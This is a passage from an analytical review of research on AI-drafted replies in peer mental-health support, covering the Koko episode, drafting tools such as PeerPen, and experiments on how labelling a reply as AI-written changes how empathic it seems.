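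He gave more detail in Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). He said recipients "could decide to read or not" the notice. He also said that messages the helper had barely edited became recognisable, "at least to me", as one grew familiar with the style.

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* gives a different account, in which Koko's leaders found that users could often tell which replies came from a bot and disliked them once they knew. This account is based on Morris's thread, so it isn't independent evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with his later explanation. But he gave that explanation only after the criticism began, and Koko has not published the data needed to check it.

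It is also unclear what people understood from the notice. Grohol (2023) reasonably called it cryptic in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*. Kokobot ran the whole service and had always supplied stock openings, so recipients could easily have taken "collaboration with Koko Bot" to mean the usual routine. The helpers may not have understood the arrangement much better. The suggestions they received came with the line "I'm just a robot, but here's an idea of how I might respond", but Graber-Stiehl (2023) reported in *Nature* that the helpers did not know at the time that GPT-3 had written them.

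### Why Koko was not a disclosure experiment

To find out what disclosure does, a researcher needs the same message with and without the label. Koko had assisted messages with a notice and unassisted messages without one, so the words and the label changed together. Let *T* be the text effect of GPT-3's words on the ratings and *L* the label effect of the notice, which is negative if the notice puts people off. Let *p* be the share of recipients who read and understood the notice, and let *S* stand for everything else that differed. The difference that Koko observed was then

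*D* = *T* + *pL* + *S*.

Morris reported only that *D* was positive, which isn't enough to determine *L*. If hardly anyone registered the notice, the ratings don't measure how people feel about AI help. If everyone did, people preferred the assisted messages even knowing that AI had helped, which is nearly the opposite of what most readers concluded from his thread.

The other differences in *S* could be large. Helpers chose whether to use GPT-3, and those who did may have written differently from the rest even without it. Assisted replies also arrived sooner, and someone in distress may well rate a quick reply more highly.

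Morris also did not publish the average ratings, only the significance level, *p* < .001, which is easy to reach with so many messages. If recipients had rated all 30,000 assisted messages and as many unassisted ones, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations, too small for any user to notice, would have been enough.

Koko has also released no ratings from before and after users learned that AI had helped write the messages. Such a comparison would be possible only if the first thread was right that users found out later, since the later account says the notice was there from the start. The statement that it "didn't work" is therefore the opinion of a few people who ran the service and had read many of GPT-3's messages. They may have been right that the messages felt formulaic, but most recipients would have seen only a handful.

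Morris's reasons for disliking the messages are stronger than his evidence. He compared an assisted reply to an e-card, which people may value less than a paper card with the same words because choosing and posting a paper card takes effort. He also wrote that machines "aren't taking time out of their day to think about you". Perry makes the same argument about effort, but on Koko a person had at least opened the message and chosen to send a reply, perhaps after very little thought.

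The thread also contains a contrary anecdote. Morris had asked ChatGPT to flatter him and act as if it cared about him. When it later wrote that it could not really care, he "genuinely felt a little bad". Reeves and Nass would have predicted roughly this reaction, even though he had known all along that he was talking to a program.

Most of the public argument was about consent. No institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on human subjects, had approved the test. Morris told Vice that a university would have treated it as exempt because it involved no deception and collected no identifying information. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs a digital psychiatry division in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone trying an unproven technology on vulnerable people should "overly disclose" what they are doing. The ethicist Art Caplan said in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental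 Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* that this was exactly how to start if one wanted to set back the use of AI in mental health. Koko responded that its clinical advisory board would discuss when to seek approval in future. Consenting to a bot's help is different from consenting to an experiment, and even by Morris's account, users learned only that a bot had helped.

### Suggestions from a newer model

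In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) tested a later model, GPT-4o, and asked professionals to judge the conversations. Twelve trained peer supporters in Singapore each texted for about half an hour with a simulated client, also run by GPT-4o, about worries such as school and friendships. After each of the client's messages, the supporter saw three suggested replies: an open question, an expression of empathy, and some reassurance or information. The supporter could send any of these short AI drafts whole.

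Nine of the twelve supporters used the suggestions, and the average rate of use across the group was 29%. They slightly changed the suggestion in 21 of the 36 uses, blended several in nine, and sent one unchanged in only six. They seem far more independent than the HAILEY group, who usually clicked to accept suggestions, but they had training and between one and ten years' experience. They worked in a laboratory with eye-tracking and a heart monitor and expected an interview about their choices, and people copy less when they are watched. HAILEY's suggestions were also single sentences, which need less editing to fit into a reply.

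Supporters had mixed feelings about the suggestions. One said some were "better than what [they] would have typed", and others found them reassuring when they were stuck. But suggestions sometimes arrived after the supporter had written a reply, and several people found them generic or "textbook". One worried that saying "I'm here for you, you are not alone" too early might make a client dependent. Reading three options while following a distressed person's messages also took effort.

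Six mental health professionals, most of them counsellors, then each watched recordings of two of the conversations. They praised supporters who adapted the suggestions to the client's own words. Their main criticism was that supporters often gave advice before they understood the problem. One client spoke of wanting to "escape from all these", a possible sign of risk, and the professionals thought that moving quickly to solutions at such moments was a serious fault. In some conversations, they judged the unused suggestions better than what the supporter had sent.

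They also gave the suggestions middling ratings, averaging 4.1 on a seven-point scale for how well the suggestions followed the principles of peer support or psychological first aid, a basic method for helping people in distress. Some suggestions stayed the same over several turns, and one described the client's trouble as "part of growing", which could sound dismissive. Sim and colleagues also report one positive and one negative correlation between use of the suggestions and the professionals' ratings, but neither is large enough to mean much with twelve conversations.

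The professionals' standard may not be the right one. Sim and colleagues point out that it comes largely from Western therapy, which values talking openly about feelings, whereas people in Singapore often express distress indirectly and may take practical advice as a form of care. The same concern applies to HAILEY, whose scoring scheme, developed by Sharma and colleagues with clinical psychologists, gives no points for advice. Some participants in the trial objected that empathy is not always what a seeker needs. A tool trained on such a scheme may make peers sound more like counsellors, which could be a loss on a forum whose members trust each other because they are not professionals.

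A counsellor in this study found one supporter's tone so scripted that he wondered whether the researchers had planted an AI to test him. The supporter was human, and the counsellor had criticised this person for ignoring the better suggestions on the screen.

### PeerPen and doubt about unassisted replies

The most recent system is PeerPen, which Kim and colleagues described in September 2026. It uses a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, that they adapted using conversations from r/SuicideWatch and members' votes on replies. In earlier tests, people rated its drafts about as highly as those of GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smaller 2025 models, so even PeerPen is well behind the best models available in 2026.

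In the study, 15 people each answered four or five real posts and talked through their choices. They rated the replies they had just submitted for empathy, giving those from drafts 4.59 out of 5 and those with revisions 4.63. Participants were satisfied with the replies they had chosen to submit, but these ratings can't establish that PeerPen improved the replies, since nobody rated replies written without it.

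The interviews are more informative. Several people who usually only read such forums said they would be more willing to answer with PeerPen's help. One described a draft as a "launch pad" that eased the fear of saying the wrong thing. This matters on forums where many posts get no answer, although people who say in an interview that they would reply may not do so in practice.

Other participants found that a poor draft gave them extra work. One said that the tool tended towards "People care about you, you should reach out for help", while her own replies would have been more personal. Another said that the drafts didn't match her voice or what she would say. One participant who had welcomed the help still feared that it "almost detaches" the writer from the person on the other side, because the writer no longer has to ask how they themselves would want to be treated in that situation.

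Kim and colleagues report mostly negative comments from participants who imagined being the seeker. A forum moderator thought that somebody in crisis might conclude "you can't even be bothered to sit down and write out a comment", and feel worse than if nobody had replied. These comments are guesses about how seekers would react. Four of the 15 participants did seek support on such forums themselves, but in the study they all only wrote replies. The controlled experiments on disclosure are a better guide to what seekers would feel.

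The most original finding is about replies that involve no AI at all. Participants expected that if PeerPen became common, readers would begin to doubt every comment, including those that people had written unaided. Kim and colleagues call this authorship spillover. Let *H* and *M* again be the ratings of a warm reply that readers believe a person wrote and of one that they know a machine wrote. If a reader can't tell which it was but thinks there is a probability *q* that it was a machine, a reasonable guess at the rating is

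*H* − *q*(*H* − *M*).

With *H* = 6, *M* = 4.5 and *q* = 0.2, a reply that Ana wrote entirely herself would get 5.7, so she loses 0.3 points because of a tool she never used. The loss per reply is small, but it affects every supporter on the forum and grows as the tool becomes more popular. Better drafts wouldn't prevent it and might make it worse, since they would be harder to tell from human writing.

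Nobody has measured this on a real forum, and participants were predicting how others would behave. But there is some evidence for the mechanism. The counsellor in Singapore suspected that a human supporter was an AI, and in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, people gave replies labelled as human lower ratings when they suspected AI had helped with them.

Reliable labels would remove much of the doubt, because readers could trust that an unlabelled reply came from a person. Kim and colleagues suggest labels that distinguish an AI-generated reply from a revised or lightly assisted one, and a setting that lets seekers decline replies with AI help. But a platform can only label help it provides. Supporters can already paste a post into ChatGPT and copy back the answer, so *q* is above zero on any forum, even one without a drafting tool. Adding a labelled tool might even lower *q* if supporters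 switched to it from unlabelled ones.

The study may understate the opposition such a tool would meet. Several communities refused to let Kim and colleagues recruit there, and some people who saw the invitation criticised the whole idea. Those who took part were at least open to AI help with writing, but several still said they would not use it to answer someone who was suicidal.

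## Whether perceived empathy survives the label "written by AI"

On Koko, the wording of the messages and the notice that AI was involved changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Psychologists can separate them in experiments by telling some participants the wrong author and explaining the deception afterwards. A platform that answers people in distress can't ethically do that, so most of the evidence comes from students and paid volunteers.

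### Separating the author from the label

If the man who missed his promotion signed up for such an experiment, he would describe his trouble, get a reply and rate it. The researchers would randomly choose whether a person or a model wrote the reply and, separately, whether to tell him it came from a person or an AI. Averaging the ratings of many people like him would give four averages, one for each combination of author and label.

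| Who wrote the reply | Researchers say "a person" | Researchers say "an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person | *B* | *F* |
| A model | *H* | *M* |

As before, *H* is the rating of a warm reply that readers believe a person wrote, and *M* is the rating of one they believe a machine wrote. *B* is the rating of a human reply with a true label, and *F* is the rating of a human reply with a false label.

The text effect is the difference between the rows, or how differently people rate the model's words and a person's when the label is the same. The label effect is the difference between the columns, or how much ratings of the same text change when it is attributed to "an AI". Crossing the two also shows whether they interact, for instance whether the AI label lowers ratings of a warm reply more than those of a clumsy one.

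A platform that replaced its volunteers' replies with machine replies, and said so, would move diagonally across the table from *B* to *M*. It would gain *H* − *B* from the words and lose *H* − *M* to the label. The share of the gain that survives is

(*M* − *B*) / (*H* − *B*).

The fraction is 100% if the label makes no difference, 0% if the label cancels the gain, and negative if people would have preferred the human reply. If *H* is no higher than *B*, there was no gain and the fraction is meaningless.

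### An early result, in which the label cancelled the gain

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, ran the full crossed design with participants who each described a complex situation they were dealing with. Either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, wrote a reply, and participants rated how heard and understood it made them feel. The chatbot's replies made participants feel more heard than the human replies did, and the chatbot detected their emotions better, but participants felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

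The two effects seem to have been about equal. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) notes that AI and human replies made Yin's participants feel equally heard when both were truthfully labelled. *M* was therefore close to *B*, and the surviving share was close to zero, although finding no difference does not show that there is none.

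Whether that is a bad result depends on the alternative. Replies labelled as AI-written did about as well as replies from a human stranger. That doesn't justify replacing Ana, but it might be a good reason to let a machine answer a post that she and everyone else had scrolled past.

Outside raters who read the replies for Yin and colleagues also found that the chatbot kept to emotional support, while people offered more practical suggestions. Part of the text effect may thus come from a habit that people can unlearn, since the coach in Lend an Ear often told participants to hold back advice.

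### The same machine reply under two labels

Rubin and colleagues, whose nine studies varied only the label on machine-written replies, measured *H* − *M* but not the text effect.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, describes the first of the nine studies. The researchers told some of the 725 participants that their partner was another participant, and told the others that it was an AI. Each participant described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while the partner supposedly wrote a reply. GPT-4 wrote every reply, with instructions to respond to the experience with understanding, shared feeling and care. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic (*d* = 0.34).

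Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.34 means that about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect, a random reader who believes the author is human will give a higher rating than a random reader who doesn't.

Zhao repeated the study at Stanford with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and usable data from 272 participants. Responses labeled as human averaged about 9.2 out of 10 and those labeled as AI about 8.5, a *d* of 0.47. The sample is too small to say that the effect has grown since the original study, but it hadn't disappeared by the end of 2025.

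People who believed that a program had written to them also gave high ratings, averaging 8.5 out of 10. Neither experiment included a plain reply under the AI label, so these ratings don't show whether most of the perceived empathy survived. People who gave eights and nines might have given a seven to any polite and relevant reply.

### Which component suffers

Across the nine studies, the gap came mainly from replies that emphasised shared emotion and care. According to ScienceBlog, the gap largely disappeared when the model's reply showed only that it recognised the person's feelings. Zhao found a similar pattern, with a clear label effect on the emotional and motivational components and a smaller, statistically uncertain one on the cognitive component. The evidence for this pattern is a little weaker than for the overall effect, because the components did not differ in Rubin's first study,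 only in later ones.

One would expect this from Perry's argument, though, and also because a seeker can check a claim about his own situation but not one about the writer's feelings.

Replies labeled as human also left people with more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. Festor and colleagues report that when the researchers offered a choice, participants were willing to wait significantly longer for a human reply when they could have had an AI one immediately. Because waiting is inconvenient, this is better evidence that people want a human in particular than a rating would be. However, they chose before reading anything, so the choice shows what they expected from each source, not how either one affected them.

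### The size of the two effects

Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed this literature in *AI-Generated Empathy*. The review covered 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching* column. They call the text effect the "AI advantage" and the label effect the "AI penalty".

The machine's advantage is consistent across studies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* reports that all 19 effect sizes collected favoured the machine's words, with a pooled Hedges' *g* (Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples) of 0.54. This means a randomly chosen machine reply would be rated above a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. A separate review found that the machine did better in 13 of 15 studies in medicine.

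Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, compared 700 people who were told that either a human or an AI had written the advice. The human label made the advice seem more empathic by 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in Rubin's first study and 0.47 in Zhao's. The penalty for the AI label averages about 0.33 across the three experiments, weighted by number of participants.

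Subtracting a penalty of 0.33 from an advantage of 0.54 would leave about 40% of the gain. This is only a rough estimate, because three experiments are not a systematic sample and the two effects come from different kinds of raters. Most of the studies behind the 0.54 asked bystanders to rate replies to a described situation, whereas Rubin and Zhao asked the people who had received the replies. A better estimate would require measuring both effects with the same raters.

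### A worked example

Festor and colleagues used short pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be about to end, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first of two experiments, 641 readers each rated five texts on a five-point scale. Readers were told that people had written all five, that an AI had, or nothing about the author.

| What readers rated | Human text, human label (*B*) | AI text, human label (*H*) | AI text, AI label (*M*) | Share of the gain kept |
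|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 4.13 | 3.91 | 55% |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.58 | 4.18 | 3.98 | 67% |
| Motivational empathy | 3.96 | 4.32 | 4.13 | 47% |
| Emotional empathy | 3.46 | 3.34 | 3.23 | No gain |

Readers rated the quality of the model's advice 0.49 points higher than human advice when it was labeled as human-written (4.13 vs. 3.64). Labeling it correctly as AI-written reduced the lead to 0.27 points (3.91 vs. 3.64), about 55% of its original size. On emotional empathy, readers thought the writer of the model's advice was slightly less likely to have felt the same, even when they believed the writer was a person, and the AI label lowered the rating by another tenth of a point.

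The 55% is a rough estimate, because none of the label effects in this experiment was statistically significant. The text effects on quality and on cognitive and motivational empathy were significant, so the gain is well supported, but the data are also consistent with a label that had no effect or one that reduced the ratings by more than estimated. Festor and colleagues used a strict significance threshold of 1%, and the label effect on quality (*p* = .038) would have passed the usual 5%.

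The choice of texts may have weakened the label's effect. They came from an earlier study that instructed both people and GPT-4 to sound human, and the researchers kept the 50 texts from each group that readers had judged most human. Such texts are not typical of what a chatbot or drafting tool produces. A reader might also not believe an AI label on one of them.

The researchers excluded 288 of the 931 people who started because they could not correctly recall their instructions. If the three groups began at equal size, the group that heard nothing about the author lost half its members, and those who remained may not be typical. They rated the quality of the model's advice at 4.08, nearly the same as the 4.13 it received under a human label. Readers who hear nothing about the author seem to rate a text much as they would if told a person had written it, which is the concern with undisclosed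 AI drafts.

The second experiment made the label much harder to miss by repeating it on every page, next to an icon of a person or a robot. After exclusions, 500 people remained. The model's advice again scored higher on everything except emotional empathy. This time the label had a significant effect on overall quality (*d* = 0.26) and on emotional empathy (*d* = 0.21). Its effects on cognitive and motivational empathy were in the same direction and missed only the 1% threshold. The share of the model's advantage that survived correct labelling was 61% for quality, 84% for cognitive empathy and 45% for motivational empathy. On emotional empathy, correctly labelled advice scored 3.05 when it came from the model and 3.44 when it came from a human.

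Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence of a bias against AI-labelled text was limited. That seems to understate the label's effect. When they made the label more visible, the average drop in quality it caused grew from 0.17 to 0.29 points, and all four ratings fell. A fairer reading of the two experiments is that the label has a modest negative effect, which better wording more than offsets for understanding but does not offset at all when readers judge whether the author shares the feeling.

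### Choosing a human and preferring the machine's reply

Kim and colleagues suggested that a platform could let seekers decline AI help. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) bears on how many would. The study let people choose between human and AI empathy and never deceived them about the source.

In three of the four studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as going to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then drew a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In the fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. Those who had chosen each source at least once later received replies to two of their situations, one for which they had chosen a human and one for which they had chosen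 an AI.

| Study | Situations | Who wrote the human replies | Chose human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Imagined | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Imagined | Crisis responders and the best of a group of amateurs | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | Participants' own | A different online volunteer for each participant | 58.4% | 0.26 |

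The first lead is in a general score of response quality, and the other three are in empathy. The AI scored higher in all four, even though participants knew which source they were reading and chose the human one more often. Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox.

The preference for humans was mild. Choosing the human deck 57% of the time means choosing it 11 or 12 times out of 20. People who can draw as often as they like may also try the other deck out of curiosity. In the fourth study, where a choice had consequences, 48% of participants chose humans more often, 26% chose the AI more often, and the rest chose each equally often.

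It may not be much of a paradox either, because people choose a source before they read anything and rate the reply afterwards. Someone in mourning may want a letter from an old friend even though they know the friend writes badly. Participants also rated only replies they had asked for, so anyone who never drew from the AI deck never rated it. The AI replies' higher ratings therefore show that labelled machine replies can please people who are willing to have them, but not how the man would react to finding an AI label on a reply when he had hoped for a person.

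Wenger and colleagues also asked participants how much effort the responder had put in, because Perry had claimed that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort. She was right that effort matters, since replies that seemed to have taken more effort also seemed more empathic. But participants rated the AI's effort higher than the people's, by between 0.23 and 0.78 points on a five-point scale. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or they may have inferred effort from the detail and polish of the replies without thinking about how the text was produced. If seekers do the same, they could think Ana had spent ten minutes on a draft she approved in a second.

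### When the AI label helps

So far the label has only lowered ratings, but *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) found a situation in which it helped people.

The researchers first asked 199 adults what they expected of humans and of AI systems. On a seven-point scale, participants rated humans higher than AI on both the capacity to empathise (6.41 versus 2.69) and the capacity to judge somebody negatively (6.20 versus 3.76).

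In the first main experiment, 600 people played a university bookshop employee who arrives late because of a traffic jam and gets a rude telling-off from the supervisor. They wrote about it to what they believed was either a coworker or an AI system. Everyone then heard the same recorded message of support.

| Afterwards, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much) | Believed support came from a coworker | Believed support came from an AI | *d* |
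|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of the supporter's judgement | 3.45 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Anxiety | 3.73 | 3.19 | 0.57 |
| Stress | 3.39 | 2.97 | 0.37 |
| Negative feelings | 3.06 | 2.80 | 0.28 |

Because a coworker might gossip, a second experiment with 1,099 people added a stranger on a support hotline. Participants feared judgement from the stranger about as much as from the coworker (averages of 3.12 and 3.21), and less from the AI (2.80). This matters for forums because the supporter there is also a stranger, and a man who writes "I feel stupid for even trying" has some reason to wonder what Ana thinks of him.

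Raveendhran and Foulk argue that the lower fear made people feel better. Their analysis is consistent with that, but they measured fear and wellbeing at the same time, so calmer people may have worried less about everything, including the supporter. They also studied minor slights and took their measurements straight afterwards, so it is unknown whether the relief would last or would help someone with a more serious problem.

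In later experiments, participants talked with a real person or a real chatbot, and the chatbot exceeded their expectations of empathy by more than the person did. This suggests a problem with the ratings in other studies, because someone who expects 2.69 and is pleasantly surprised may mark a reply as very empathic *for a machine*. If so, ratings under an AI label are too high to compare directly with ratings under a human one, and the label reduces perceived empathy by more than *H* − *M* suggests. It would also help to explain Wenger's results, because a person who chooses between two decks compares them with each other rather than with a separate expectation for each.

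### Why the studies disagree

The AI label cancelled the AI's advantage in Yin's experiment and removed perhaps half of it in Festor's. One likely reason is that Yin's participants had a problem and hoped somebody would understand it, while Festor's were reading advice to an imaginary friend and could judge it mostly as a piece of writing. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also used raters who weren't seeking support themselves, and these raters scored the AI's replies higher than human ones under either label, even when the humans were trained crisis responders.

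But bystanders penalise replies labelled as AI-written. Reis and colleagues found a penalty when nobody had received a personal reply, and Festor and colleagues found one when readers could not overlook the label. Recipients and bystanders probably differ only in degree. To measure the difference, researchers would have to show both groups the same replies, labelled as written by AI and by a human.

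The AI's lead seems to depend heavily on how good, or how tired, the human writers are. In Wenger's table, the lead fell from 0.83 points with imagined situations to 0.26 with real ones, which could mean that people react differently to their own troubles than to invented ones. But the third study also used imagined situations, and its lead was only 0.18. Both the third and fourth studies used different human writers from the earlier ones. In the first study, five students wrote 40 replies each, which would be tiring, while each volunteer in the fourth wrote to one participant. The pooled 0.54 is therefore not a fixed gain that a platform could expect over its own volunteers.

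Rubin's results and Raveendhran and Foulk's conflict more sharply, since the AI label made Rubin's participants feel worse and Raveendhran and Foulk's feel better. The kind of trouble participants had may explain the difference. Raveendhran and Foulk's participants had just been scolded, so it was a relief to have an audience that couldn't look down on them. Rubin's could describe any emotional experience, and in many of these, such as grief, people have little to be ashamed of and more reason to want a listener who feels something. The studies also measured different things, and a person can become less anxious about a supporter's opinion while also feeling less cared for. On a platform, the label might put off some seekers and reassure others, and a single average rating would hide both effects.

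Participants' familiarity with AI is a weaker explanation. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have grown used to friendly text written by machines, and Raveendhran and Foulk ran their first two experiments in 2021, before most people had tried a chatbot that could hold a conversation. But the label effect Zhao found at the end of 2025 was as large as the original one.

### The results and the two forms of the media equation

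In its strong form, the media equation is *M* = *H*, and these experiments are strong evidence against it. In four independent sets of experiments, people told that an AI was the author perceived less empathy in the same words. Rubin's participants also reported different emotions after reading, which is hard to explain with the usual defence that a question about empathy prompts people to stop and reason about machines. Raveendhran and Foulk's results don't support the strong form either, because people who responded to an AI just as they do to a person would have feared its judgement just as much.

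Testing the weak form requires comparing two replies that readers believe a machine wrote, one warmer than the other. Half of Festor and colleagues' second experiment comes close to this, though they didn't design it for this purpose. Readers in that half saw advice by GPT-4 and advice by people, all labelled as AI-written, and thought that an AI had written all of it.

| Under the AI label | AI text (*M*) | Human text (*F*) |
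|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 4.13 | 3.37 |
| Motivational empathy | 4.19 | 3.83 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.05 | 3.12 |

Readers who believed a machine had written the texts still found more understanding and more care in one than in another. The weak form therefore holds for those two components. It fails for shared feeling, but that test is not fair, because readers found no more shared feeling in the model's words than in the human advice even under the human label. The human advice was presumably not cold, so a comparison with a plain reply might show larger differences. However, these readers were bystanders, who can call a text understanding without responding to anyone.

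Raveendhran and Foulk report some of the better evidence for a social response, although they use it for the opposite purpose. People who believed that an AI had read about their humiliation were less afraid of its opinion than people who had told a coworker were of the coworker's. But when asked whether they worried about the impression they had made on the AI and what it thought of them, their average answer was still 3.00, the middle of a scale on which 1 meant "not at all". If that worry was about the AI, many people minded what a program thought of them. Some of it may have been left over from the supervisor, however, and the experiment had no comparison group that wrote to a blank form.

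## Whether it survives learning that a human supporter had AI help

In most labeling experiments, readers learned that either a person or a machine had written to them. On a platform with a drafting tool, both often contribute to a reply. The man who missed his promotion would learn that Ana read his post and decided to reply, and that a model helped her with the wording.

Ana's involvement could help, because someone who can mean "that must really hurt" chose to send it. It could also do harm, because the label reflects on her in a way it wouldn't on a chatbot. The man may wonder whether she was in a hurry, unsure of herself or not very interested. He might think less of her even if he values the reply.

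Let *A* be the empathy rating of a warm reply when readers know that a person sent it with AI help. As before, *H* is the rating when they believe a person wrote it alone, and *M* is the rating when they know a machine wrote it. *A* should equal *H* if all readers want is a caring sender, and *M* if any use of AI spoils the reply. *A* could even be lower than *M*, since people can feel let down by a person who takes a shortcut. A forum moderator in the PeerPen interviews feared that seekers would react this way.

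### When readers suspect help

Rubin and colleagues asked participants who received replies labelled as human how much they thought AI had edited the replies. According to Wenger and colleagues, the more AI editing participants suspected, the less empathic they found the reply and the less supported they felt. An earlier version of Rubin and colleagues' paper, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, covers five studies with 3,471 people and reports that believing AI was involved at all also weakened positive emotions. Ratings were still favourable overall.

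The participants had described their own troubles and received personal replies, which makes this some of the most relevant evidence on assisted messages. But the researchers did not randomly assign who would suspect AI. GPT-4 or a similar model had written every reply, so the suspicious participants were right, and some may have become suspicious because their reply sounded formulaic, which would probably have lowered their rating anyway. People who distrust strangers may also both suspect AI and give low ratings.

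The earlier version also has a more hopeful result for Ana. In one study, participants chose how long they would wait for a human to respond to their experience instead of getting an AI response immediately. In another, the human would only read about the experience. The waiting times did not differ, and some people said they would wait up to two years in either case. The lack of difference suggests that people want a human to know what happened to them, even one who writes nothing back, though it doesn't prove that reading and responding are equally valuable, and two years is hard to take literally. A supporter who sends an AI draft can still meet that want by reading the post carefully.

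### When readers know about the help

Reis and colleagues tested a mixed label in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. One group thought a human had written the advice, another thought an AI had, and a third, of about 350 people, saw the label "human + AI". The third group rated the advice as less empathic than the human-label group did (*d* = 0.26), and no differently from the AI-label group. *A* was therefore about equal to *M*, so adding a human to the label did not raise the empathy ratings. The groups were large enough to reveal a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and a second study found the same pattern. However, people may want different things from medical advice than from comfort, and the label did not say what the human had done.

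The sender's part was clearer in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (Liu, Kang and Wei, 2023). The researchers asked 208 adults to imagine that they had been good friends with someone called Taylor for years. Participants wrote Taylor a short message about their burnout, a conflict with a colleague or their upcoming birthday. They then learned that Taylor had drafted a reply. In one version Taylor revised it alone, in another an AI system helped to get the tone right, and in a third a member of an online writing community helped.

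People minded even though the AI only revised the reply, a fairly light form of help. They thought Taylor had made less effort, were less satisfied with the friendship and felt less sure that Taylor liked them as a close friend. According to ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend*, all participants got the same description of the reply, including that it was "thoughtful".

Help from another person did no better than help from the AI, which suggests people object to a friend handing over part of the job, whoever takes it on. But each kind of help had only about 70 participants, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation between them.

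### A weaker signal or a bad sign?

A label could lower opinions of Ana in two ways. The man might take her use of AI as evidence that she is cold, or he might find her warm words less convincing. Khadpe and colleagues designed two studies to separate these explanations in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. They reasoned that if using AI is itself evidence of coldness, it should make the sender of any message seem colder. If it only makes a message weaker evidence of what its sender is like, it should not make the sender of an unpleasant message look worse, and might even make them look better.

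Participants imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, then read a text message from him. For half of them, the message ended with the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". In the first study, 119 people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write as John had. The researchers divided the warm-person rating by the sum of both ratings, so 0.5 means the message is no evidence of whether John is warm or cold. An apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. A message blaming the participant scored 0.39 without the label and 0.50 with it, although this change was not statistically significant on its own.

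In the second study, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| John's message | No label | AI-assistance label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm by about 0.9 standard deviations when he thanked somebody and 1.3 when he apologised. It did not make him seem colder when he boasted or blamed, even though those ratings were near the middle of the scale and had plenty of room to fall. This is good evidence against the idea that AI help is always a bad sign. The evidence that AI help softens an unpleasant message is weaker, because his warmth ratings rose when he boasted or blamed but neither increase was significant.

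Without the label, John's average rating was 1.63 points higher for the two warm messages than for the two cold ones. With the label, the gap was 0.49 points. The label therefore removed about 70% of the effect of his words on how warm he seemed.

Khadpe and colleagues also asked the 139 people who saw the label why John had used AI. About half of the 145 reasons they gave were that he needed help finding the words. Others were that the subject was sensitive or that he was short of time. Only 9 concerned disregard for the other person. The researchers count another 11, about laziness, as doubts about John's competence, although laziness towards a friend seems to belong under disregard too. Even counting those, most people gave him an innocent excuse, but this did not restore the lost warmth.

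Observers can be harsher. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies in which Claessens, Veitch and Everett asked 3,935 British participants what they thought of people who used AI for various tasks. Using it for a love letter, an apology or wedding vows made someone seem less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. This was true even when the person had finished the task themselves, had a good reason for using AI and was open about it. Using AI for code or schedules attracted much less criticism, so people were not simply objecting to the time saved.

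### Empathy as a promise

In 2023, Perry argued that a machine's empathy lacks value partly because it requires nothing of the machine. Her newer paper, *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), explains why that matters and deals with replies that people believe AI has edited. She proposes that when one person shows real empathy for another, the recipient updates their expectations about how close the two are and how committed the other person will be in future. Empathy that requires little of the person giving it, or is automated or outsourced, is a poorer guide to closeness and future commitment.

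On this account, a kind message comforts people partly because it suggests that someone will be there next time. The psychologist Desmond Ong similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy strengthens a relationship and so gives people someone to rely on later. If Taylor spends an hour finding the right words, the friend can reasonably expect help with the next crisis too, but ten minutes spent with an AI system is weaker evidence that Taylor will help again.

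Liu and colleagues' results fit this well, since their participants became less certain that Taylor liked them. Participants were also less satisfied when they thought Taylor had made less effort. But people who already think badly of a sender may also rate the sender's effort lower. Experiments can address this by varying effort itself. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied the effort of both the person telling the story and the person responding. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

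But readers can misjudge effort. Wenger's participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the people had. A label may correct such a mistake by making the man think about how Ana wrote her reply.

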